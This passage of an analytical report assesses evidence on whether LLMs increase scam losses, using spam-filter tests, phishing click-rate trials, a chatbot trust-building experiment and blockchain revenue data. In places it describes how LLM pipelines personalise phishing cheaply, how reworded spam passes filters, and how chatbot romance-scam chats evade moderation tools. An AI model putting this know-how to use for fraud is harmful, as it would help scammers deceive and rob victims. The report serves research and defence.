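Between late 2022 and April 2025, the LLM-written share of the spam in Barracuda's data rose from practically nothing to about half. Over roughly the same period, robocalls stayed within their usual range, and Kaspersky's spam share for 2025 was lower than before LLMs. There is no sign in these series that total volume doubled as AI use grew, but they are too coarse to rule out a smaller increase, or a large one in a particular type of scam. Teams calls grew as AI use spread, but scammers may have moved there for other reasons. Microsoft notes that Teams traffic typically bypasses secure email gateways, which many companies use to filter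 mail, and that a chat seems more legitimate when a colleague appears to have started it.

### Tests of filters on LLM-written text

If LLMs raised the share of scam messages that pass filters, more scams could reach people even if scammers sent no more messages. Researchers have tested this by running LLM-written emails through filters.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, on a public collection of spam that was almost 20 years old. One set of emails kept the original headers, which record technical details such as an email's route. Another had only basic fields such as the sender and subject, so the filter had to rely mainly on the text. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the emails that SpamAssassin caught. The filter let through 9.4% of the reworded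 emails with original headers and 73.7% of those with minimal headers. A simple program that swapped individual words got at most 0.4% past the filter.

The paper's headline result, 73.7%, comes from only 137 emails. With minimal headers, SpamAssassin let through 91% of the spam before the LLM changed anything, so few caught emails were left to reword. Including the emails that passed unchanged gives a better idea of what the LLM contributed.

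| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails tested | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Passed unchanged | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Caught at first, passed after rewording | 107 | 101 |
| Passed in total | 1,011 (42.8%) | 2,003 (95.8%) |

Rewording increased the number of emails that passed the filter by 12% with original headers and by 5% with minimal ones. If the other rates in the funnel equation stayed the same, losses would grow by the same percentages. The model refused to reword about a fifth of the emails, and the totals count those as caught, so a more compliant model would have gotten somewhat more emails through. Josten and Weis were unsure how much the age of the emails and the choice of filter affected the result. They also used SpamAssassin with its default settings, which missed 38% of the decades-old spam, so it is a poor stand-in for the filters that large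 mail providers run.

Tests on commercial filters are more relevant but harder to interpret. *SoK* cites one in which 86.4% of LLM-written phishing emails passed Gmail's filter. In 2008, less than 0.01% of Storm's pharmacy spam reached the researchers' Gmail inboxes. Most of that difference may have nothing to do with AI, because Storm sent hundreds of millions of emails from hijacked computers, and filters react to the sender and the volume as well as the text. To isolate the effect of the LLM, researchers would need to send human-written phishing emails from the same accounts in the same numbers.

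*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, a Teesside University study, tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. It describes many traditional filters as no longer enough against such text. With 63 emails, a measured pass rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A test of this size can detect a filter that fails badly, but it is too imprecise to track gradual changes from one year to the next.

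### What a public pass-rate series would need

Microsoft (2026) publishes something close to a pass-rate series, a quarterly comparison of email filters that began in July 2025. It reports how many high-severity threats each filter missed, meaning it didn't detect them before delivery, per 1,000 users. From February to April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer than its nearest competitor, but Defender is Microsoft's own product. Misses per 1,000 users also don't measure the pass rate, because they would double if scammers sent twice as many emails and the filter stayed just as good.

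Microsoft also reports that Defender accounted for an average of 96% of the malicious emails removed after delivery, up from 70.8% in the previous quarter. Other companies' add-on products removed the rest. The figure leaves out malicious emails that no product ever recognised, so it doesn't measure the share of missed threats that Defender eventually removes.

A proper series would count all the scam emails that arrive at a provider, including those it refuses outright, and the number that reach an inbox. The provider can't directly count the scams its filter misses, so it would have to estimate them by having people check a random sample of delivered mail. The sample would need to be large. If one delivered email in 10,000 is an undetected scam, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, and chance could easily make that four or sixteen. Estimating the number to within about 10% would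 take roughly 4 million emails. The provider could manage with fewer by checking more of the emails that its filter rated slightly suspicious and weighting the results to correct for this. It would still need a way to protect its customers' privacy.

The definition of a scam would also have to stay the same between periods. When a provider improves its definition, it could apply both the old and new versions to the same months so readers can see how much of a change is real. YouMail's May 2026 figures show how much a new definition can change a data series in a single month.

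The provider could measure AI's part in the pass rate by running a calibrated detector, like the ones Hao and colleagues used, on both the caught and the delivered scams. That would give separate pass rates for LLM-written and human-written emails. Scammers who use LLMs may also have better sending accounts or choose different targets, so the fairest comparison would be between LLM-written and human-written emails from the same sender in the same week.

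## Opening, clicking and replying

After a message gets past the filter, the scam works only if the recipient responds. Researchers can test this stage by sending different emails to random groups of people and comparing how many respond. These trials are the best evidence on whether LLMs make messages more persuasive, but their click rates range from under 4% to about 80%, and much of that variation is unrelated to AI.

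### How researchers record responses

Opens are the weakest measure. Senders can't directly see when someone reads an email, so they usually include a tiny invisible image with a different web address for each recipient. When the recipient's mail program fetches the image, the sender's server logs an open. If the program blocks outside images, the server misses people who read the email. Other mail services load every image automatically, which logs an open even if nobody has looked at the email. Security software can do the same while checking a message.

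Suppose 400 of 1,000 recipients read an email. If 100 of those readers block images, and mail services load the tracking image for 150 people who never read the email, the sender will record 450 opens. That total is close to the true 400, but a third of the recorded opens are false and a quarter of the real readers are missing.

Even a real difference in open rates may not lead to a difference in clicks. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 9,129 employees of a large public university. A job offer written by a person had an open rate of 54.7%, and one written by GPT-4 had 47.4%, a gap too large to be chance. But similar shares of recipients clicked, 4.5% for the first and 4.8% for the second. Finance staff also clicked on about the same share of emails as faculty and researchers (13% against 12%), though they opened far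 fewer (36% against 68%). Perhaps finance staff were more easily convinced once they had opened an email, or perhaps more of them blocked images.

To measure clicks, researchers send each recipient a link with its own code, and the server logs each visit. Security software can still produce false clicks, as it did in the Storm study. In a trial with 25 people per group, one false click adds four percentage points to a group's click rate. Submitted login details are better evidence because security software is unlikely to fill in a form, though a suspicious person can type a made-up password.

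Replies are easy to detect because they arrive in the sender's mailbox, but the sender has to exclude out-of-office messages and complaints. Bethany and colleagues logged replies, but their results cover only opens, clicks and entered data. The other trials also focus on links, so they are more relevant to phishing than to romance scams or emails from fake executives, where the scammer usually needs a reply.

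### Personalised emails at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of email on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig. The researchers first searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the employees.

For most of these people, one small LLM pulled the relevant facts from the first five search results, and another turned them into a profile. A third picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email, often a conference invitation or a request to collaborate. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher wrote the emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

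Everyone else got one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset request, adapted from a template in the university's earlier security training. The other was an invitation, written by GPT-4o, to a survey about communication at the university.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (share of delivered) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |
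| Generic, LLM-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
| Personalised by LLMs | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts, show which underlying rates would fit the data reasonably well. The paper gives 10.0% for the LLM-personalised emails because it divides those clicks by emails sent, while its other rates use emails delivered.

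Having an LLM write the generic email didn't visibly increase clicks. The data are compatible with a click rate anywhere from 1.6 percentage points lower to 0.9 points higher. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because one email was about a password and the other about a survey. The survey email also had a lower delivery rate (80% against 89%). Dead addresses alone can't explain the difference, since the researchers assigned the two emails at random.

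Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by LLMs almost triples the click rate. That comparison mixes two kinds of recipients, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, but most people who got a generic one did not. Among people who got generic emails, those with public information clicked more than those without (5.9% against 3.6%), perhaps because fewer of their accounts were inactive.

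The researchers randomly assigned the people with public information to the different emails, so a comparison within that group is fairer. The click rates there were 10.4% for LLM-personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, a ratio of 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5). On a logarithmic scale, the choice of recipients accounts for about 40% of the headline gap and the emails for 60%. The LLM-written survey invitation alone had a click rate of 6.8% in this group. Compared with that email, the ratio is only 1.5, and chance could just about explain the difference.

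More information about a person didn't make the emails work better. Czybik and colleagues divided recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles:

| Length of profile | Clicked on LLM-personalised email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and the emails drifted from the facts about the person. Well-known academics may also get so many real invitations that another one is easy to ignore, but the trial didn't test this. The generic rates come from only about 180 people per row, so they are less certain than the others.

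### The price of personal detail

The 4,010 personalised emails cost Czybik and colleagues about $120 to produce, or $0.03 each. About $100 of that was the estimated cost of renting one graphics processor for 50 hours, and the other $20 was for web searches. Heiding and colleagues reported a similar cost of $0.04 per email in 2024, using commercial models.

We can apply the measured click rates to an invented mailing to 10,000 people with public information.

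| Email | Clicks | Cost of writing the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | About 590 | Almost nothing |
| Personalised by LLMs | About 1,040 | $300 |
| Personalised by a person | About 2,420 | 1,170 hours of work |

Personalising the emails with LLMs cost about 66 cents per additional click. Human writing gets far more clicks, but it would cost about $2,600 even at $2.25 an hour, a global average wage. That is $1.08 per click, compared with $0.29 for the LLM-personalised emails.

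These figures leave out the work of building the system. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that this took 260 hours, or about $16,000 at an engineer's wage. Spread over 4,010 emails, that adds $4 to the cost of each one, but over a million emails it adds less than two cents. Personalisation is therefore cheap mainly for scammers who send a lot of email or rent a system someone else built.

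In the trial, a larger share of people clicked on LLM-personalised emails than on generic ones, so a scammer who switched from generic emails would gain from persuasion. For a scammer who already wrote personal emails by hand, switching to an LLM would cut the click rate by more than half, and the benefit would come from volume. The single graphics processor produced about nine emails in the seven minutes the researcher needed to write one. At the measured rates, those nine would bring about four times as many clicks as the one written by hand.

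Personal details made phishing more effective long before LLMs. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites an older study in which using information about people's social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. LLMs make it practical to include some personal detail in every email.

### The same request in different words

Bethany and colleagues came closest to testing wording alone. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails, which appeared to come from inside the university. The emails were a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and a job offer. The researchers then lightly edited the human emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject matter, personalisation and urgency.

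| Email | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: LLM-written | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Rates are shares of recipients unless stated otherwise. The overall difference in clicks is small. The paper marks it as statistically significant, but its test value of 1.84 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among people who clicked, 44% entered data, whether a human or an LLM wrote the email.

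GPT-4 did clearly better with the eclipse email. But the comparison involves only one email by each writer, so it can't show whether GPT-4 is generally better at such emails or the professional happened to write a weak one. Settling that would require testing more emails and more writers, not just more recipients.

The request and its apparent sender mattered far more than who wrote the email. The supervisor's request got 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer. A follow-up questionnaire had 34 respondents, all of whom had entered data. They gave an average score of 4.77 out of 5 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, compared with 3.43 for urgency. An LLM can't supply a supervisor's address, which a scammer would have to steal or imitate.

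Because the researchers edited the human emails to match, the trial can't show whether LLMs choose better stories than people do. It suggests that when the story and sender are the same, GPT-4's style has little or no advantage over a professional's. It might have a much larger advantage over the style of a scammer who writes poor English.

### Trials with volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 people recruited around a university an offer of a $25 Starbucks gift card (*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023). The control group got an existing phishing email about Starbucks. The other groups got an email written by GPT-4, one written by people following the "V-Triad" (rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant), or one that combined the two.

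The click rates were 19–28% for the control email, 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for the V-Triad and 43–81% for the combination. The paper gives ranges because only 77 of the 112 participants answered the follow-up email, and it calculates the rates with and without inactive people. Anyone who clicked counted as active, so excluding inactive people could only raise the rate. In a later article, Heiding and colleagues gave the midpoints of three of these ranges as single figures: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the combination.

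All these rates are probably much higher than a scammer could expect. The participants had signed up for marketing emails and a $5 Amazon gift card, so they were unlikely to be surprised by an email about a gift card. Those who didn't click got the same email again three days later. GPT-4's email didn't mention the university by name, but a small change to the instructions fixed this in the combined version.

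In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, the click rates correspond to 3 of 26 people for the control email, 13 of 24 for the human experts' email and 14 of 26 for the fully automated emails. In a fourth group, which received AI-written emails that a person had checked, 14 of 25 people clicked. The automated emails clearly drew more clicks than the control email, but the groups were too small to show how they compare with the experts' email. The true click rate for either could be more than 25 percentage points higher than for the other.

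The journal version also describes a formatting error that changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. About 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, which leaves about 5 clicks among the other 13 people, or 38%. The error may therefore have raised the experts' click rate to match the AI's.

The AI also had a different task from the experts, who wrote one email about research opportunities for their whole group while the AI researched every recipient. In the TU Braunschweig trial, where a person also personalised each email, the human-written emails got more than twice the click rate of the AI-written ones. The trials also used different models to write the emails. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Czybik and colleagues ran a much smaller model on their own hardware.

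*SoK* repeats industry figures of 54% and 12%, which match this trial so closely that they probably come from it. If so, a widely quoted comparison is based on 17 clicks among 52 volunteers.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-generated emails "successfully compromised" 11% of 108 senior volunteers. That is about 12 people, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The figure covers only AI-generated emails, so it doesn't show whether human-written ones would have done worse. The lower rate doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than students, since the two groups got different emails under different conditions.

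Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) studied employees of real organisations in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*. Czybik and colleagues' review of the field reports that the study had 36,699 participants and click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. LLM-written emails outperformed traditional phishing in some cases but not all.

| Trial | Recipients | Comparison email | Click rate: comparison | Click rate: LLM-written |
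|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 volunteers | Existing phishing email | 19–28% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 volunteers | Edited spam | 12% | 54% (personalised) |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 employees | Professional's version of the same request | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Weinz and colleagues | 36,699 employees | Traditional phishing | Lower than LLM-written in some cases | Above 30% in some organisations |
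| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | None reported | None reported | 11% ("compromised") |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 employees | Human-written generic email | 4.9%* | 6.8% generic*, 10.4% personalised |

(*Among people with public information.)

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from what the recipients expected. Volunteers who have agreed to receive emails are more likely to welcome one. But at TU Braunschweig, all employees got a notice about phishing training a week before the first emails went out. It told them to delete anything suspicious and not to click on links, even if they thought the email was part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues reasonably expect higher click rates without such a warning.

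*Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that rates of dangerous interactions with phishing emails varied widely between organisations, and concluded that results from a single organisation don't generalise to other industries. A click rate from one university is therefore not a substitute for the response rate in a real scam.

The ratio between two groups in the same trial is more informative, because both groups work in the same place and have had the same warnings. But these ratios also vary between trials. LLM-personalised emails got 4.7 times the click rate of edited spam in the 2024 volunteer trial, and 1.8 times that of generic emails at TU Braunschweig. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, where both versions made the same request, the ratio was 1.1. The LLMs' advantage was smallest where the comparison email was most similar to theirs. This suggests that much of the larger gaps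 came from the choice of topic and the use of personal detail, though three trials with different models and recipients aren't enough to prove it.

The TU Braunschweig trial doesn't isolate the effect of personal detail either. The personalised emails had different senders and topics from the generic ones, and a conference invitation without personal facts might also have beaten a password reset. A cleaner test would send the same invitation with and without those facts.

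None of these trials used a model released in 2026. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found it produced better profiles than their small models, so newer models would probably get more clicks. They treat the 24.2% for human-written emails as an upper bound, but one person wrote those emails, spending seven minutes on each, and a strong model could conceivably do better.

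Two studies published in 2026 collected people's judgements instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, LLMs wrote emails based on the Instagram posts of 200 people, and participants found them less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers did not send the emails to the people whose posts were used. The other study, *Engineered Persuasion*, names the TU Braunschweig trial as the closest field comparison to its own work.

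### What the trials hold fixed

All these researchers took steps to get their emails delivered. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the university added the sending server to its filter's list of trusted senders. Bethany and colleagues' emails bypassed filtering, and Heiding and colleagues sent theirs in batches of ten. The click rates therefore don't reflect how hard it would be for a scammer to get a million personalised emails delivered.

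The trial also fixed the number of test emails at one per employee at TU Braunschweig, so it can't show how they would respond to a tenth flattering invitation in the same month. If every scammer personalised their emails, a mention of someone's research might soon stop being a reason to trust an email. The trial measured the gain among people who rarely see such emails, and that gain could shrink as the method spreads.

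It was also easier to write convincing emails to these recipients than to most people. Universities publish their employees' names, jobs and interests, and conference invitations are common in academia. Even so, the researchers found no usable information about 48% of employees. People contacted at home may have less public information linked to their email addresses, although social media could make up for this.

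Finally, nobody lost money in these studies, and the share of people who go further after clicking varies between scams. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, about 50% of those who clicked on the supervisor's request went on to enter data, compared with 23% for the job offer. Czybik and colleagues sent everyone who clicked to an educational page, so they couldn't measure how many would have entered data.

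Counting passwords entered instead of clicks could reverse the result. Someone who clicks on a password reset already expects to type in a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may only want to see the programme. Among people with public information, 4.9% clicked on the password reset and 10.4% on the LLM-personalised emails. If those who clicked on the personalised emails then entered their passwords less than about half as often as those who clicked on the password reset, the personalised emails would collect fewer passwords despite getting about twice as many clicks.

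## From reply to payment, and how much each victim pays

The trials with test emails end when the recipient clicks or types a password. A romance or investment scammer still has weeks of conversation ahead at that point. The payment rate and the loss per victim depend on how well those conversations go and how many the scammer has time for.

### The labour behind a long scam

Gressel and colleagues worked out how one division of about 300 people in Myanmar was staffed, using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 260 of them (87%) made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 40 or so handled the payment stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers between stages.

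Most of the labour therefore goes into conversations that may never produce a payment. Much of this work is scripted, and some workers said they copied and pasted dialogue they were given. Chatbots could let the division cut its staff or hold many more conversations, but senior staff would still have to take over once a victim was ready to invest. If chatbots delivered three times as many of these victims and the senior staff had no spare time, the staff would presumably pick the wealthiest. The payment rate would then fall and the mean loss per victim would rise, as they would in a shortage of mule accounts.

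From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. At least three quarters mentioned language tasks such as translating, polishing tone and drafting replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% mentioned trials of automation, such as one worker using a model to talk to several victims at once. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so these shares may not hold for scam compounds in general.

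In an interview, an AI specialist at one syndicate said that LLMs saved time and made the scripts more convincing. Saving time would let the same staff handle more victims, while more convincing scripts are a persuasion effect. The interviews include no counts to show which effect is larger.

### AI at the ping, the zing and the sting

OpenAI's three steps cover the same path as the funnel in fewer stages. The ping runs from sending to the first response. The zing, which stirs up emotion, and the sting, which extracts money, together determine the payment rate and the loss per victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams, both very likely run from Cambodia, that used OpenAI's models at all three steps.

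| Step | "Date Bait", a fake dating service | "False Witness", a fake service for recovering scam losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | Text for paid social media ads, which led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist | Posts and ads for at least six fake law firms |
| Zing | Romantic messages, partly automated, and messages pressing victims to complete paid "tasks" | Messages in the style of a lawyer, and fake bar association cards |
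| Sting | Daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim at the end | Messages telling victims how to pay in cryptocurrency and prove they had paid |

The steps can overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers another likely Cambodian scam, in which victims paid to unlock earnings that didn't exist. The first text message was both the ping and the zing, because it already promised implausibly high pay for little work.

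The Date Bait scammers asked for increasingly large payments, then a final one they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah, which is about $1,200 at recent exchange rates, though OpenAI gives it as $12,000. The network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest it took in thousands of dollars a day. Assuming 300 victims a month and $3,000 a day, the mean loss per victim would be about $300. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, and OpenAI couldn't verify what the scammers wrote.

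OpenAI considers targeted ads a key driver of engagement in Date Bait, and doesn't credit AI with most of the network's reach. It thinks a scam's method of distribution matters a great deal however much AI the scammers use. In its 2025 case study, OpenAI found that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI primarily for scale and efficiency, which fits a volume effect better than a persuasion effect. However, OpenAI mostly sees what scammers type into its models, and has no record of how many people paid the same scammers before they had AI.

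### A week of chat with a person or a chatbot

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on the trust-building stage. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an LLM.

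The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scam tactics. The LLM partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Additional software made it seem human by splitting long replies into short messages, adding typing errors and waiting before answering. The software also summarised each day's chat for the model to refer back to, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

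On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The LLM got 46% of participants to do so (about 10 of 22), and the human partners got 18% (about 4 of 22).

With so few participants, the true rates could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the LLM and from 7% to 39% for the humans. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the LLM's, a standard test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is 0.18, and chance could explain the difference. The paper calls the difference significant but gives only the two percentages.

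The trust questionnaires provide stronger evidence (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The LLM's lead was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection, and less certain in reliability, which includes keeping promises (p = 0.076). Reliability might matter more than emotional trust or connection to someone deciding whether to hand over savings.

The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the LLM recommended a productivity app, and they gave different pretexts. The LLM had prepared for its request two days earlier by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve an app. Some participants may have found a productivity app more useful or the LLM's pretext more believable. Having both partners recommend the same app for the same reason would have removed this problem.

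Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM and the rest to the human. They may have talked to the LLM more because they liked it more, or grown to like it because it was always available. A human scammer with dozens of chats open can't give each target that much attention. Some of the LLM's advantage may therefore come from its availability rather than better wording, although both would raise the payment rate.

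Real scammers might have done better than these human partners. Gressel and colleagues point out that their staff lacked months of practice in manipulation and the desperation of people forced to meet quotas. The experiment may therefore overstate the LLM's lead over workers in a scam compound. But the experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably perform better.

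Some participants briefly suspected that the LLM partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people who expect chatbots would recognise one sooner, in which case the LLM's success rate would fall as such scams became better known.

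Automated safety tools may not do much to stop these conversations. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance scam chats and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The tools flagged a few chats, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. By contrast, Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of chats from a tax scam, in which the scammer makes threats. Messages early in a romance scam are mostly friendly, so any single one contains little for such a tool to detect.

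### What installing an app can stand for

Installing an app is a reasonable stand-in for one step of a real scam, when the victim installs a fake investment platform. But that is only part of the path from reply to payment:

payment rate = share of repliers who stay until the request × share of those who install the app × share of installers who deposit money

The experiment measured the second factor. It couldn't measure the first, because participants had agreed to chat every day and received a small payment for finishing. A real target can stop replying at any time, and many do so early. The third factor was absent because no one had to risk any money.

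The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which could have raised compliance with both, because a request from someone connected to a university study is less alarming than one from a stranger. But the app request came with a link, and the study's rules banned links to outside websites, which could have lowered compliance. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would pay a chatbot scammer.

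The LLM's roughly 2.5-to-1 advantage over the human partner could carry over to payments if people who installed the app were equally likely to deposit money in both cases. Suppose 1,000 people reach the request with each kind of partner, and 455 install the app for the LLM and 182 for the human. If 10% of each group deposits money, the LLM produces about 45 victims and the human about 18. But some people might do a small, free favour for a pleasant chat partner and still refuse to invest. If only 4% of the LLM's group deposited money and the human's rate stayed at 10%, each would produce about 18 victims.

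A syndicate's senior staff would also take over at about this point, so the trust that a chatbot had built would have to carry over to a new writer. The experiment did not measure how much each victim would then lose.

### Mean and median losses

The funnel equation uses the mean loss per victim, but a few very large payments can dominate that mean, as they did in the Twitter giveaways. Researchers also need the median to tell whether a change in losses affected most victims or only a few.

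Suppose nine victims of an investment scam lose $100, $200, $300, $500, $1,000, $2,000, $5,000, $10,000 and $80,900. The table shows three ways their losses could change.

| | Victims | Total loss | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine victims | 9 | $100,000 | $11,111 | $1,000 |
| Everyone loses 50% more | 9 | $150,000 | $16,667 | $1,500 |
| Only the largest loss grows, by $50,000 | 9 | $150,000 | $16,667 | $1,000 |
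| Nine more people lose $100 each | 18 | $100,900 | $5,606 | $100 |

A scam that had become more persuasive to victims in general might produce the second row. A single victim with more savings than the scammer expected could produce the third. The two rows have the same total and mean, and only the median differs.

In the last row, the mean falls by half and the median by 90%, even though the original nine people lose as much as before. This could happen if chatbots made it worthwhile to pursue people whom a human scammer would have dropped, as Herley's model predicts. The loss per victim can therefore fall without the scam becoming less convincing.

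The mean is also unreliable in small samples. Removing the victim who lost $80,900 would lower the original mean from $11,111 to about $2,390, but the median only from $1,000 to $750. If a researcher compared a few dozen victims of AI-assisted scams with a few dozen victims of other scams, one person's loss could produce a large difference in means.

Victims of long scams often pay several times, which adds another step to the calculation:

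mean loss per victim = mean number of payments per victim × mean size of a payment

This works only with means. If one victim pays $500, then $2,000, then $10,000, the mean payment is about $4,170, but the victim's total loss is $12,500. Asia Times, which carried an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, gives an average scam payment of $2,764 for 2025. *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026* (Stone, 2026) quotes FBI figures that work out to a mean loss of about $117,000 per complaint about cryptocurrency investment fraud that year. The two figures cover different groups of people and scams, so repeated payments probably explain only part of the gap.

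### Scams that bought AI tools

The most detailed comparison of scammers' takings comes from Chainalysis, which presented it to the US Senate in January 2026. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had visible links to Chinese AI vendors with scams that had no such links. The vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and LLMs.

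| Measure | Type of average | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation | Mean | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day | Median | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Incoming transfers per day | Mean | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

(The testimony uses the word "average" for the first and third rows, which presumably refers to the mean.)

The linked scams took in 9.3 times as much money per day as the others and received 9.0 times as many transfers. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the linked scams and $133 for the others, a difference of 4%. On a logarithmic scale, the number of transfers accounts for about 98% of the gap in daily revenue.

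Burns Koven infers from the extra transfers that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once, and then treats the higher revenue as a sign that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive. But if each transfer brings in about the same amount, nine times as many transfers would account for the higher revenue, so the revenue is not separate evidence of persuasion.

Dividing a median by a mean gives only a rough guide. The result, about $138, is a twentieth of the average payment that Chainalysis reports for all scams, so it isn't the mean size of a transfer. To compare typical operations, we would also need the median number of transfers. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the medians were 10 a day for linked scams and 3 for the others. The linked scams would then take in 2.8 times as much per transfer. If the medians were instead 30 and 1, the linked scams would take in less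 than a third as much. The near-equality could therefore be an accident of mixing two kinds of average.

A small number of very large operations probably pull up the mean revenues. An operation earning the median of $518 a day would need 1,388 days, or nearly four years, to reach the mean of $719,000. For the linked scams, the same calculation gives 661 days. Few scams are likely to last that long.

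We also can't infer the number of victims from the number of transfers, since 36 transfers a day could come from 36 people who each pay once or from four people who each pay nine times. Extra transfers could reflect a persuasion effect as well as a volume effect, because a more convincing scammer could persuade more of the same targets to pay or each victim to pay again. The figures give no sign that linked scams received larger payments, but they don't show why there were more transfers.

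Chainalysis could count the different addresses that sent money to each operation, as Liu and colleagues did for the Twitter giveaways. The count would be approximate, because one person can use several addresses and an exchange can send many customers' payments from one address.

### Who buys the tools

Large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools because they have more money to spend and more conversations to automate. An operation with more wallets and transfers also gives Chainalysis more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor. Either would make the scams linked to AI vendors look more successful even if the tools had no effect.

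This bias could be large, judging by the figures for other purchases. According to Burns Koven, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and their average transaction was four times as large. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective, and their average transaction was twice as large. If "effective" refers to total revenue, the kit buyers received about 172 times as many payments as regular scams, and the account buyers about 119 times as many.

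Asia Times reports that some phishing kits probably cost less than $500. If buying one could multiply an ordinary scammer's income by 688, nearly every scammer would have done so by now. More likely, big, professional operations buy kits and small ones don't. The big operations may well buy AI tools too, in which case the gap between AI-linked scams and the rest is partly due to kits, accounts and experienced staff.

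The comparison group also contains scammers who use AI. Only some scammers pay for AI tools with cryptocurrency, and the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly used consumer ChatGPT accounts. An operation that paid for these by card would be counted among the scams with no visible link. This would hide part of any effect of AI, while the difference in size would exaggerate it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

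Chainalysis also found that 76% of the linked scams were high in both daily revenue and number of transfers. This adds little, since an operation that receives more transfers usually takes in more money too. It would be more useful to follow each operation before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare it with operations of similar size and growth rate. Even then, any change might have another cause, such as the buyer hiring more staff in the same month.

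### Larger payments in 2025

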